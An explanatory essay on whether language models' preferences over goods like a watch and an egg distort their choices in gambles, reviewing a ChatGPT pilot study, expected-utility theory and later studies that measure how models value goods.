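# Do Language Models' Preferences over Ordinary Goods Distort Their Choices in Gambles?

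## What a preference for the watch should and should not change in a gamble

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When asked whether a watch is worth more than an egg, a model will usually say yes. People also ask these models for help with choices whose outcome depends on chance, such as an investment, an insurance policy or a bet. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, treats all of these as gambles and calls whatever a person stands to win or lose the prize. Researchers who test models on gambles want to know whether a model's judgements about goods distort its choices when those goods are the prizes, and whether a bad choice results from the model's values or from its handling of chance. The watch and the egg come from *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E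 2*, in which Tang and Kejriwal (2023) gave ChatGPT a series of small bets on coins and dice.

A model learns to rank a watch above an egg from human writing, without owning a watch or needing a meal. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true next word more probable. Human text puts watches at tens or thousands of dollars and eggs at cents, so a model that predicts such text well will tend to rank the watch higher. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely.

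### Price, utility and stated preference

"Worth more" can mean several things. A good's price is what the market charges for it, and its utility is a number for how much a particular person wants it. Bernoulli (1954) distinguished the two in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English version of a Latin paper from 1738. He wrote that the price depends on the thing itself and is the same for everyone, while the utility depends on the circumstances of the person making the estimate.

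Bernoulli describes a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The ticket pays ten thousand on average. Bernoulli thought the poor man could sensibly sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both men know the odds and can work out the average, but they differ in what the money would do for them.

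Similarly, someone who has not eaten since yesterday and cannot sell a watch before morning may well want the egg more than the watch, without being mistaken about the price of either.

A stated preference is a third thing, the answer a model gives when asked what it, or people in general, would rather have or consider worth more. A model that answers "the watch" may be reproducing market prices, predicting what most people would pick, or reporting a preference that affects its own choices, and the answer alone does not show which. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured models' preferences with established choice tasks from behavioural economics, then had the same models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the good of the group. The measured preferences did not consistently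 predict how the models played, which is some reason for caution about assuming that a stated preference affects a model's choices.

### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's money value times its probability. Suppose that a watch costs $50 and an egg $0.30. A fair coin wins the watch on heads and loses the egg on tails:

0.5 × $50 − 0.5 × $0.30 = $24.85

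No single toss pays $24.85. The figure is the average over many tosses, and because it is above zero the gamble beats not playing. Now replace the coin with a die that wins the watch only on a 1 and loses the egg on anything else:

1/6 × $50 − 5/6 × $0.30 ≈ $8.08

The player now loses five times out of six, but the gamble is still a good one. It is favourable whenever the watch is worth more than five eggs, or $1.50 at these prices.

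Expected utility is calculated the same way, with utilities in place of prices. Suppose winning the watch is worth +10 to the hungry person and losing the egg is worth −5. The coin then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5, and the die has 1/6 × 10 − 5/6 × 5 = −2.5. This person should accept the coin and refuse the die, even though the die is worth about $8 at market prices.

Those utilities can be measured by varying the chances in a gamble until the person no longer cares whether they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, later, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the hungry person is indifferent about a die roll that wins the watch on a 1 or a 2 and loses the egg on the other four faces, then one third of the watch's utility balances two thirds of the egg's. The watch must therefore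 count for twice as much as the egg, as +10 and −5 do.

A ranking shows that the model prefers the watch to the egg, but not by how much. This is enough to mark an answer about the coin, which is favourable if winning the watch matters more than losing the egg. It is not enough to mark an answer about the die, which is favourable only if winning the watch matters more than five times as much as losing the egg.

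Utility also explains why a cautious answer need not be wrong. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. Under that rule, the coin flip is worth about $22.29 to someone with $100 and about $24.82 to someone with $10,000. The poorer person would therefore do better to take a certain $24, and a model could reasonably recommend this even though it means giving up 85 cents of expected value. Bernoulli noted that expected value and expected utility nearly agree when the stakes are small, so expected value is a fair measure for most watch-and-egg bets. But under the same logarithmic rule, refusing the coin flip outright makes sense only for someone whose entire wealth is about thirty cents, the value of the egg.

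### When the preference ought to count

The coin flip, in which heads wins a watch and tails loses an egg, is worth $24.85. Its mirror image, in which heads wins an egg and tails loses a watch, is worth −$24.85. The probabilities are the same, so the gambles differ in value only because a watch is worth more than an egg. A model that ignored this difference would have no basis for choosing between them. A model's preference for the watch should therefore influence its choice, and that influence is not evidence of distortion.

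What matters is the route. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set out the two components that expected-utility reasoning requires, beliefs about the unknown state of the world and preferences over outcomes. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

where the sum runs over the possible states *s* (heads or tails, say), P(*s*) is the probability of each, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the action brings in that state. The preference for the watch belongs in u. It has no business in P.

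It also matters whose u is used. If a user asks which bet to take without mentioning their tastes, market prices are a sensible default, especially if the question is about "expected gains". Once the user says they would rather have the egg than the watch, that default no longer applies. The mirror-image bet is then better because it offers a chance of the egg and risks only the watch.

### Four faults

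A bad choice does not reveal its own cause. Abels and colleagues warn that a researcher who assumes that a model perfectly maximises some utility function risks mistaking its reasoning errors for preferences. Their remedy is to estimate a model's preferences together with its decision habits, such as short-sighted planning or occasional random lapses. A single coin flip needs less machinery than that, but the same caution applies. At least four different faults can spoil a choice between gambles on goods:

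- The model has the value difference and does not use it. It answers that a watch costs more than an egg, and then that the coin flip for the watch breaks even.
- The prize shifts the probability. The model puts the chance of rolling a 1 at one in six when an egg is at stake and at one in four when a watch is.
- An attractive prize outweighs poor odds. The model recommends paying ten eggs for a one-in-a-hundred chance of the watch, which is $3.00 for something worth 50 cents.
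- Someone else's valuation replaces the user's. The user has asked for the egg, and the model recommends the bet on the watch because it, or most people, would rather have a watch.

ChatGPT's answers to Tang and Kejriwal included a clear case in which the model had a value difference but did not use it. There is also evidence that models borrow people's valuations. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, that two invented currencies had equal value but that people favoured one of them. The models then leaned towards a sure sum in the favoured currency over a lottery, and they still did so, though less strongly, when the sure sum was worth half as much as the lottery. This result involves two of the faults, because the copied preference also overrode the expected value.

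These faults are easy to confuse from outside, because any of them can lead a model to recommend buying the ten-egg ticket. If the model, asked separately, puts the chance of winning at one in a hundred and the watch at $50, then the prize has led it to neglect the odds. If it instead puts the chance at one in ten, the ticket is worth $5.00 by that figure and the purchase is sound, so the mistake is in the probability. If it gets the odds right but thinks that watches cost $500, the ticket is again worth $5.00, and the model has handled chance correctly but overvalued the watch. Telling these faults apart takes three questions: what the goods are worth, how likely the event is, and which option to take.

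The answers to those questions also need to be checked for consistency. Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that the first answer could not influence the second. The tasks were medical diagnoses and involved no prizes. The decisions reflected some information about the patient that the reported probabilities did not, although the gap was small for the strongest models. A model's elicited probability, the one it reports when asked, is therefore decent evidence of what drives its choices, and better evidence in stronger models.

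### Why belief and desire stay apart

The second fault on the list violates prize independence, the rule that the probability someone gives to an event should not depend on what they stand to win or lose on it. For example, a die is no more likely to land on 1 when the prize for a 1 is a watch.

Savage (1972, first published in 1954) gave the classic statement of the rule. He imagines a person who has two eggs, one brown and one white, and is offered a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, we can infer that they think it is more likely to be good. This inference works only if the size of the prize does not affect the choice, and Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the person to switch eggs because the prize had changed from a dollar to a penny. This assumption became P4, the fourth postulate of his theory of rational choice.

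The theory requires that the prize not affect which event someone bets on, because a choice depends on both belief and desire. Someone who bets on the brown egg might think it fresher, or might care more about the outcome attached to it. If both eggs carry the same prize, only belief can explain the choice. But if the prize could change the belief, the same person might bet on one egg for a dollar and the other for a watch, and there would be no single probability to infer. Ramsey sketched a theory of this sort in the 1920s. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all of the postulates acts as if they had exactly one set of probabilities for events and a utility for each outcome, with the utilities fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen for the scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory distinguishes belief and desire from the start: states of the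 world, which the agent cannot control, are the objects of belief, and outcomes are the objects of desire.

A related assumption is that a prize is equally desirable whichever way the event turns out. Suppose someone can choose between getting an egg if the shop is shut tomorrow and getting one if it is open. They may choose the first because an egg is worth more when nobody can buy one, so we can't infer from their choice which outcome they think is more likely. Coins and dice avoid this problem because how they land doesn't affect what the prize is worth.

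A prize can also change a probability for good reasons. If a stranger offers to bet a watch against an egg on a toss of their own coin, the generous terms are a reason to suspect that the coin is biased. Savage pointed out that a person might also guess carelessly for a penny but think properly for a dollar, and so change their mind when the prize goes up. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. The same may be true of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. If such a model writes more steps when the stakes look high, its probability could change because its arithmetic improved. Formal tests of prize independence have to allow for such changes.

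A bet with a language model is always hypothetical, a difficulty that does not arise with the man with the eggs. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that nobody can actually pay a model its winnings, and that it is unclear whether a model would care about money if someone could. Savage had already considered asking people what they would do in a given situation, a method halfway between asking them how they feel and watching what they do. He regarded it as a compromise between economy and rigour when the aim is to predict behaviour. For checking whether a set of decisions is consistent, the method seemed to him to be "just the right one".

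## What the watch-and-egg questions to ChatGPT showed

Tang and Kejriwal posted their pilot in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. They published a revised version, *Evaluating deep generative models on cognitive tasks* (2023), in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. They tested whether the model's choices followed the rules of expected-utility theory. They wrote the questions in plain language, without trying to trick the model, and judged its advice and the reasoning it gave. The watch and the egg came from a larger experiment they ran on older language models in 2022.

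### A coin, a watch and an egg

Tang and Kejriwal began by asking ChatGPT whether a watch usually costs more than an egg. It replied that watches range from a few dollars to tens of thousands, that an egg costs a few cents, and that in most cases the watch costs more. This answer is about price, but they also took it as the model's preference. The difference matters little when the questions that follow are about expected gains.

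They then asked ChatGPT whether to bet on heads in a fair coin flip that wins the user a watch on heads and loses an egg on tails. ChatGPT advised against it. It noted that the watch was worth more than the egg, but put the expected gain at zero because winning and losing were equally likely. It did not multiply those chances by the value of the goods, which at the prices used earlier gives an expected gain of $24.85.

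When asked about betting on tails, ChatGPT again gave a gain of zero, this time for a bet nobody had offered, in which the bettor loses a watch and wins an egg. When asked whether it would be best not to bet at all, it agreed. In explaining why, it described betting as an expected loss in one sentence and as breaking even in the next.

Tang and Kejriwal marked all three pieces of betting advice as wrong. The advice about tails is less clearly wrong, because the question never explained what betting on a side involves. A user can accept or refuse a flip to win a watch or lose an egg, but has nothing to bet on heads or tails. The wording comes from the 2022 experiment in *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, where Tang and Kejriwal assumed that the bettor puts up some money and gets it back if the coin lands on the chosen side. They left this stake out of the questions so that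 a model's weak arithmetic would not affect its answers.

Their account of the rules is also inconsistent. In the main text, the coin delivers the watch or takes the egg whichever side the bettor chose. In the appendix formulas, a bettor on heads can win the watch but never loses the egg, and a bettor on tails can lose the egg but never wins the watch. With a stake of $10, the possible readings give these expected values:

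| What betting on a side means | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No stake; heads accepts the flip and tails takes its other side | $24.85 | −$24.85 |
| $10 stake, by the appendix formulas | $20.00 | −$5.15 |
| $10 stake, by the main text | $19.85 | $19.85 |

On all three readings, betting on heads is better than not betting, so ChatGPT was wrong to advise against betting at all. Its advice against betting on tails was right on two of the three readings, though for a bad reason.

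### Two mirrored bets

The next question avoided the problem of the stake by offering a choice between two complete bets. One was the original coin flip, the watch bet. The other was its mirror image, the egg bet, in which heads wins an egg and tails loses a watch. ChatGPT said that the bets were equal and that it did not matter which one the user took. It reasoned that winning a watch and winning an egg were "equal in value", although it had answered the price question by saying that a watch costs more.

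This mistake is more basic than miscalculating an average. On heads, the bettor wins a watch with the watch bet and an egg with the egg bet. On tails, the bettor loses an egg with the watch bet and a watch with the egg bet. Anyone who prefers the watch to the egg does better with the watch bet however the coin lands, so the right choice requires no knowledge of probability and would be the same if the coin were biased.

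Tang and Kejriwal then replaced the watch with $100 and the egg with $1. ChatGPT calculated expected values of $49.50 and −$49.50 and recommended the better bet. In the revised version, they suggest that the model's training text probably contained many problems about sums of money and few about household objects. They could not inspect that text, but their later review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), cites related evidence from other researchers, who found that GPT-3.5 made more consistent budgeting decisions than people did but got much worse when the prices appeared in a less standard form.

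Another difference is that the dollar question includes the numbers to multiply, while in the question about goods the model must come up with them. This could explain why ChatGPT did not calculate an expected value for the watch, but not why it failed to choose the watch bet, since that only requires ranking the two goods.

### Stating the preference

The authors next repeated the question about the watch bet and the egg bet, adding that the user preferred a watch to an egg. ChatGPT recommended the watch bet. When they reversed the preference, it recommended the egg bet. Both answers are correct. This is the pilot's most useful result for anyone trying to get better choices out of a model, because a few words about the user's tastes corrected an answer that ChatGPT had got wrong without them.

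It is less clear how the repair worked. ChatGPT may have used the stated preference as a utility and compared the outcomes, or it may have matched the word "prefer" next to "watch" to the option containing "win a watch". *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) warns researchers about such shortcuts, in which a model reaches the right answer through word associations. Neither of ChatGPT's explanations included the fact that heads and tails were equally likely. The two explanations also had nearly identical wording, with only the goods and the bets swapped. The authors usually asked the questions of one experiment in sequence, so the answer about the egg may have followed the pattern of the answer about the watch.

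Ivanova recommends control conditions to separate such explanations and gives an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small. Researchers deleted the first half of such sentences, which should have reduced the models' scores to chance, but the scores stayed above chance. Some of the models' earlier success must therefore have come from associations between words.

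A similar control for the watch would keep the goods the same and change only the odds. Suppose a user who prefers watches can choose between a coin that wins a watch on heads and loses an egg on tails, and a die that wins a watch on a 1 and loses an egg on anything else. Both options contain the words "win a watch", so ChatGPT could not identify the better one just by matching words. The coin is better because it wins the watch half the time instead of one time in six, and loses the egg less often. Tang and Kejriwal did not ask questions like this, so their results show that ChatGPT followed a stated preference, but not that it weighed the preference against the odds.

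### A die with unequal chances

One question did involve unequal chances. The user rolls a die, gets a watch on a 1 and gives up an egg on any other number, and wants to maximise expected gains. ChatGPT correctly gave the chances as one in six and five in six. It also correctly multiplied each chance by the value at stake, giving an expected gain of a sixth of the watch's value and an expected loss of five sixths of the egg's value.

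At the earlier prices, the expected gain from the watch is $8.33 and the expected loss from the egg is $0.25. ChatGPT didn't use any prices. It concluded that giving away the egg had "a higher expected value" because that outcome was more likely, but still told the user to roll the die, take the watch on a 1 and hand over an egg otherwise.

Tang and Kejriwal called this answer ambiguous, which seems fair. Rolling is the right advice, but it contradicts the reasoning before it, and the rest of the recommendation only repeats the rules of the game. The question is partly responsible, because the user asks what they should do without making clear that they may decline to play. But ChatGPT made the same error as in the coin question, judging the outcomes by how likely they were and leaving out how much they were worth. This had made the two sides of the coin look equal, and with the die it made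 the egg look more important than the watch.

### Consistency between bets

The remaining questions tested whether ChatGPT's answers followed certain axioms, rules that a rational person's preferences should satisfy. The independence axiom requires that a preference between two prizes hold when each is mixed with the same alternative. For example, someone who prefers a watch to an egg should also prefer an even chance of a watch or a computer to an even chance of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT answered correctly both when the user preferred the watch and when the user preferred the egg. Here too the question stated the preference, so ChatGPT could have answered correctly just by picking the option that contained the preferred good.

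Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Tang and Kejriwal described three bets that each offered a 50% chance of a computer and a 50% chance of another item, which was a watch, an egg or a television depending on the bet. The user preferred the watch bet to the egg bet, and the egg bet to the television bet. ChatGPT answered that the user had no preference between the watch bet and the television bet, since both could yield a computer. It made the same mistake with a car, a television and an egg, ranked in that order. The first ranking put an egg above a television, but the second matched ordinary prices, so a clash with the usual value of the goods cannot explain both failures.

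Another question tested Savage's sure-thing principle. If two bets share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it with another outcome in both should not change which bet someone prefers. In the example, the user prefers bet A to bet B, and both include a 30% chance of an egg. Bets C and D are meant to be the same two bets with a diamond in place of the egg, so the user should prefer C to D. ChatGPT instead said the choice depended on whether the user valued diamonds more than cars or computers.

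In the February version, however, the question as printed does not test the principle. Bet B's 10% chance of nothing becomes a 10% chance of a computer in bet D. The chance of the diamond in bet D is 10% instead of 30%, so its chances add up to only 80%. A version with money has a similar flaw, because a $300 prize becomes $500 and is no longer the same on both sides of the comparison.

There is another discrepancy in a question about two bets with three outcomes each, which the authors marked as correct. The better bet, as printed, has a 50% chance of winning $2,000, a 40% chance of winning $300 and a 10% chance of winning $300:

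0.5 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $300 + 0.1 × $300 = $1,150

ChatGPT gave $830. Its working includes a 40% chance of losing $500, which appears nowhere in the printed question.

Tang and Kejriwal corrected all three questions in the revised version but left ChatGPT's answers unchanged. The corrected three-outcome bet now includes the $500 loss, and its expected value is $1,000 − $200 + $30 = $830. Most likely, ChatGPT was given the correct questions and Tang and Kejriwal miscopied them when writing up the pilot. If so, its answer about the diamond did violate the sure-thing principle, and its $830 was correct. The error doesn't affect the recommendation, since the other three-outcome bet was worth only $330, but the journal version is the better source for anyone reusing the questions.

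ChatGPT also correctly compared a nested bet with a simpler one. The nested bet offered an even chance of $1,000 or a second coin flip to win or lose $100, for an expected value of $500. The simpler bet offered an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $300, for an expected value of $350. Tang and Kejriwal were somewhat surprised that a model that had failed a question about a single coin flip got this right, and they described its performance as unpredictable. The use of dollar amounts explains much of the difference but not all of it, because in the money version of the sure-thing question, ChatGPT calculated nothing and told the user that the choice depended on which bet they valued more.

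### Which fault the answers reveal

ChatGPT's clearest fault was failing to use a known difference in value. It gave the watch too little weight. Everyday judgements about goods had too little influence on these answers, although the bad recommendations alone might suggest that such judgements had distorted the model's choices.

The questions could not have shown whether ChatGPT lets an attractive prize outweigh poor odds. In every coin question that used the ordinary ranking of the goods, the option that could win a watch was also the best one, so a model that always chose the chance of a watch would have scored perfectly. The die version has the same weakness, because the watch is unlikely but still worth the risk. A question can expose this fault only if the option that could win a watch is a bad one, as with the ten-egg ticket for a remote chance of a watch.

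ChatGPT also gave the correct chances for the coin and the die, so there is no sign that the prize changed its probability estimates. This is weak evidence, because the odds of a fair coin or a six-sided die are so familiar that a model can recite them whatever the prize. Tang and Kejriwal also did not ask for the probability of the same event with the prizes swapped.

The pilot provides a little direct evidence on whether ChatGPT replaced the user's values with other people's. The authors told it twice that the user preferred an egg to a watch, once for the mirrored bets and once for the independence question, and both times it answered according to that preference. These are only two answers, and both could have come from matching words, but they are some evidence that the model could set aside the ordinary ranking of a watch above an egg.

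### How much a single conversation can show

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. Tang and Kejriwal ran each experiment in one short session and report no repeated trials or error rates. Suppose that ChatGPT had a 70% chance of getting each version of the mirrored bets right, with or without a stated preference, and that its answers were independent. It would then fail on the plain goods and succeed on the dollars and both stated preferences with probability

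0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

About one in ten sets of sessions would therefore show exactly the published pattern even if neither money nor a stated preference made any difference. For comparison, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked each model every question ten times in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

The answers were not independent either, because ChatGPT's replies depend partly on earlier messages in the conversation. It gave its verdicts on tails and on not betting after a message in which it had already valued the flip at zero, so the three errors may be one error and two repetitions of it. In an informal check, Tang and Kejriwal corrected grammatical mistakes such as "a egg" in some questions and asked them again, and the answers were largely consistent. This makes pure chance a less likely explanation for the failures, though they do not say how many questions they repeated or how many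 answers changed.

The authors also graded ChatGPT's answers themselves. An independent annotator checked their judgements of the picture-drawing model in the same study and agreed with all of them, but they mention no such check for the bets. One would have been useful for cases like the die, where the advice and the reasoning conflict. The pilot also had no human comparison group, which Tang and Kejriwal later required of studies in their review. The review's table of decision-making studies does not list the pilot.

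Kejriwal wrote in The Conversation in April 2023 that the ChatGPT case studies confirmed that decision-making remained an unsolved problem even for much larger models. A handful of single answers is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. Ivanova advises against both enthusiasm based on a few isolated successes and scepticism based on isolated failures, and the pilot had both successes and failures. It does show that ChatGPT could state which good cost more and still, at least once, treat the difference as irrelevant to a bet.

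Tang and Kejriwal identify their model only as ChatGPT, which OpenAI was updating at the time. Ivanova recommends that researchers report the date of an experiment on a commercial system, because the company may update the system without notice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list updates on 9 January, 30 January and 13 February 2023, and the one on 30 January was meant to improve the model's mathematics. GPT-4 became available to paying users on 14 March. Anyone who tried to replicate the coin question that spring could have been testing a different model. The results also can't be used to predict how recent models choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials where it was worth more than the sure alternative and in 2.6% of trials where it was worth less.

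## Finding out what a model thinks goods are worth

To trace a bad choice to its cause, we first need to know the value a model assigns to the goods. Tang and Kejriwal relied on a single question about prices to find this out. A fuller test measures these values more carefully before offering the model any gamble.

### Four ways of asking

| Question | What the answer measures | Whose valuation it is |
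|---|---|---|
| Which costs more, a watch or an egg? | Knowledge of prices | The market's |
| Which would you rather have? | A ranking | The model's own, or one it has learned from people |
| What would you pay for the mug, or accept for it? | A value in money | The same, mixed with knowledge of prices |
| Which should this user take? | The trade-off the model makes for someone else | The model's guess at the user's |

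The price question is easy to mark because it has a right answer, but it tests only knowledge. Tang and Kejriwal's 2022 questions about high-value and low-value items were similar.

"Which would you rather have?" is a question about preference, but a model's answer may reflect other people's preferences. In a study whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. We would expect this if the model had learned typical human tastes, just as the average height predicts a stranger's height better than another stranger's height does. The model is therefore useful for studying people, but its answers to questions about "you" may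 not measure anything specific to the model.

When a model chooses for a user it knows nothing about, it has to use some default. Details about the user should change its choice, so a measured value applies only to the user description used to measure it.

### Controls

Some models favour an option because of where it appears. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose hotel rooms for a user. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to pick the first room whatever it offered. Asking every question in both orders cancels this bias on average, but can also hide it. A model that always picks option A will choose a watch over an egg in exactly half of the trials, which looks like indifference between the two. Researchers therefore need to record the results for each order separately.

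Another check is to make both options the same item, such as the same watch. A consistent chooser should then pick each label equally often. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, included this among six tests of consistency for choices between investments. Models did worst on this test and one other.

Wording can matter even more than order. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose premium goods more than twice as often, on average, when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by 36%. Testing only one wording would have given a precise but misleading estimate of how strongly these models prefer premium goods.

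Each question should also go into a fresh session. It helps to ask the questions both with and without "equal" as an allowed answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that a forced choice between two options mixes genuine preferences with other influences. A model that must pick one option will do so even when it has no preference. If "equal" is allowed, however, the model may choose it to avoid committing itself.

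### Turning paired choices into a scale

A model that is nearly indifferent between two goods will pick each of them about half the time, and one with a strong preference will almost always pick the same good. The logit formula uses this to place goods on a scale. If *v* is a good's position on the scale, the probability of choosing the watch over the mug is

P(watch over mug) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*(watch) − *v*(mug)))

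Turned round, the distance between two goods is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose that a model sees each pair 20 times, ten in each order. It picks the mug over the egg 16 times and the watch over the mug 18 times:

*v*(mug) − *v*(egg) = ln(16/4) ≈ 1.39

*v*(watch) − *v*(mug) = ln(18/2) ≈ 2.20

With the egg at 0, the mug is at 1.39 and the watch at 3.58. The scale predicts that the odds of choosing the watch over the egg, a pair not used to build it, are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If the model picks the watch only 14 times out of 20, no single scale fits its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also used 20 trials per pair and tested its scales on choices not used to fit them, but it used a bell-curve formula instead of the logit.

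Buchanan and Foster point out that language models use a rule of exactly the same form as the logit formula. A model gives a score to every word or letter it could produce next, and its program uses this rule to turn the scores into probabilities. When the answer is a single letter, A or B, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature, a setting that makes the output less random when it is lowered. Halving the temperature would double every distance in the example and raise the mug's share against the egg from 80% to 94%, without changing the scores. Distances are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

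The zero point is also arbitrary, so the ratio of the two scores doesn't show that the watch is worth 2.6 times as much as the mug. Analyzing a gamble in which the player can lose an egg requires a meaningful zero, which researchers can set by including "nothing" among the options.

A capable model will probably choose a watch over an egg 20 times out of 20, and the logarithm of 20/0 is infinite. Varying the number of eggs avoids this problem. The model might choose between one watch and ten eggs, then a hundred, then a thousand, with the number adjusted until its choices split evenly. At the prices used earlier, this should happen at about 167 eggs. Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between goods in a similar way, by fitting a curve to the utility of different quantities. For the die bet, asking whether the model prefers one watch to five eggs is nearly enough, though a fifth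 egg may be worth less than the first.

The order in which a model ranks goods is more reliable than how strongly it prefers one to another. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but the order stayed relatively stable. Choices in the coin flip can therefore be graded more reliably than choices in the die roll.

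### Prices inferred from choices

Researchers can work out what a model would pay for something without asking it for a price. Reusens and colleagues gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone and cancellation terms. The prompt said that the user relied on the assistant to make every decision. They fitted a logit formula in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a room's utility. For GPT-4o, in ordinary units, club access added 7.44 and every extra HK$1,000 on the price took away 5.52. Club access therefore offset a price increase of

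7.44 / 5.52 × HK$1,000 ≈ HK$1,350

The table gives some of the results in Hong Kong dollars, beside estimates for people from a 2015 study of hotel guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

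Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, came closest to the guests on five of the six features. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a reference, since a model that values a refund more than hotel guests did is not mistaken. A greater concern is that part of the value of club access came from its description. The prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers removed those words, Llama's figure fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The club might be worth less without the breakfast, but a hotel could exploit the same effect by describing its favourite features at length.

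Information about the user changed the values much more. Gemini always took the cheaper room when it was told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible. When it was told that the user's company was paying for a business trip, its choices implied a value of HK$92,562 for club access, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. Price sensibly had little effect on its choices when an employer was paying, but the calculation divides by that effect, which makes the implied value enormous. The figure does not mean that Gemini would have spent that much.

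In *Cash or Comfort?*, an earlier study by an overlapping group, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse money in exchange for a user's inconvenience. They varied the reward between €0.10 and €1,000, repeated each offer five times and defined the price as the reward a model accepted half the time. For an hour's wait, that price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers were hard to defend, such as accepting €1 for a ten-hour wait or refusing €1,000 for waiting zero minutes.

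Models that refused a free €1,000 often explained afterwards that the offer was suspicious. If that was the real reason, they refused because they doubted the offer was honest, not because they didn't value the money. Even in a question without dice or coins, a model's answer can therefore depend on both how much it values a good and how likely it thinks it is to receive it. Stating that the offer is genuine can reduce this problem.

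The prices also depended on how the researchers asked. Putting the request in the user's own voice lowered Claude's price for the hour from €11.09 to €6.74 but raised DeepSeek V3's from €1.82 to €4.41. Asking in Chinese raised Llama 3.3's price from €0.96 to more than €1,000. All six models are now old, so these figures are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how current assistants value an hour.

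### When choices and prices disagree

Newer models still give conflicting answers when the method of measuring their preferences changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same kind of conflict in people in the 1970s. For example, when people are offered an 80% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $40, both worth $8 on average, they often choose the safer bet but ask for more money to sell the riskier one.

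In 2026 an experimenter looked for this reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier bet, plus eight check pairs in which one bet was plainly better. In separate sessions, the experimenter asked each model which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each bet for. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

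To measure disagreement, let *c* be the share of answers that choose the safer bet and *q* the probability that the model prices the safer bet higher, with ties counting half. A choice and a price then disagree with probability

*c*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *c*)*q*

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate of disagreement between its choices and prices is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%. In the main format, this rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

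Some of this is noise, since a model that answered at random would score 50%. But if choices and prices came from the same noisy ranking, *c* would equal *q* and the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common. Instead, at the highest reasoning settings, models chose the safer bet while pricing the riskier one higher in 25.4% of cases, and did the opposite in 5.3%. Disagreement was rare on the check pairs, so the models could compare bets when one was clearly better. Their choices and prices conflicted when one bet had a better chance of winning and the other had a larger prize. A common explanation for this pattern in people is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. The experiment could not show whether this is also true of models.

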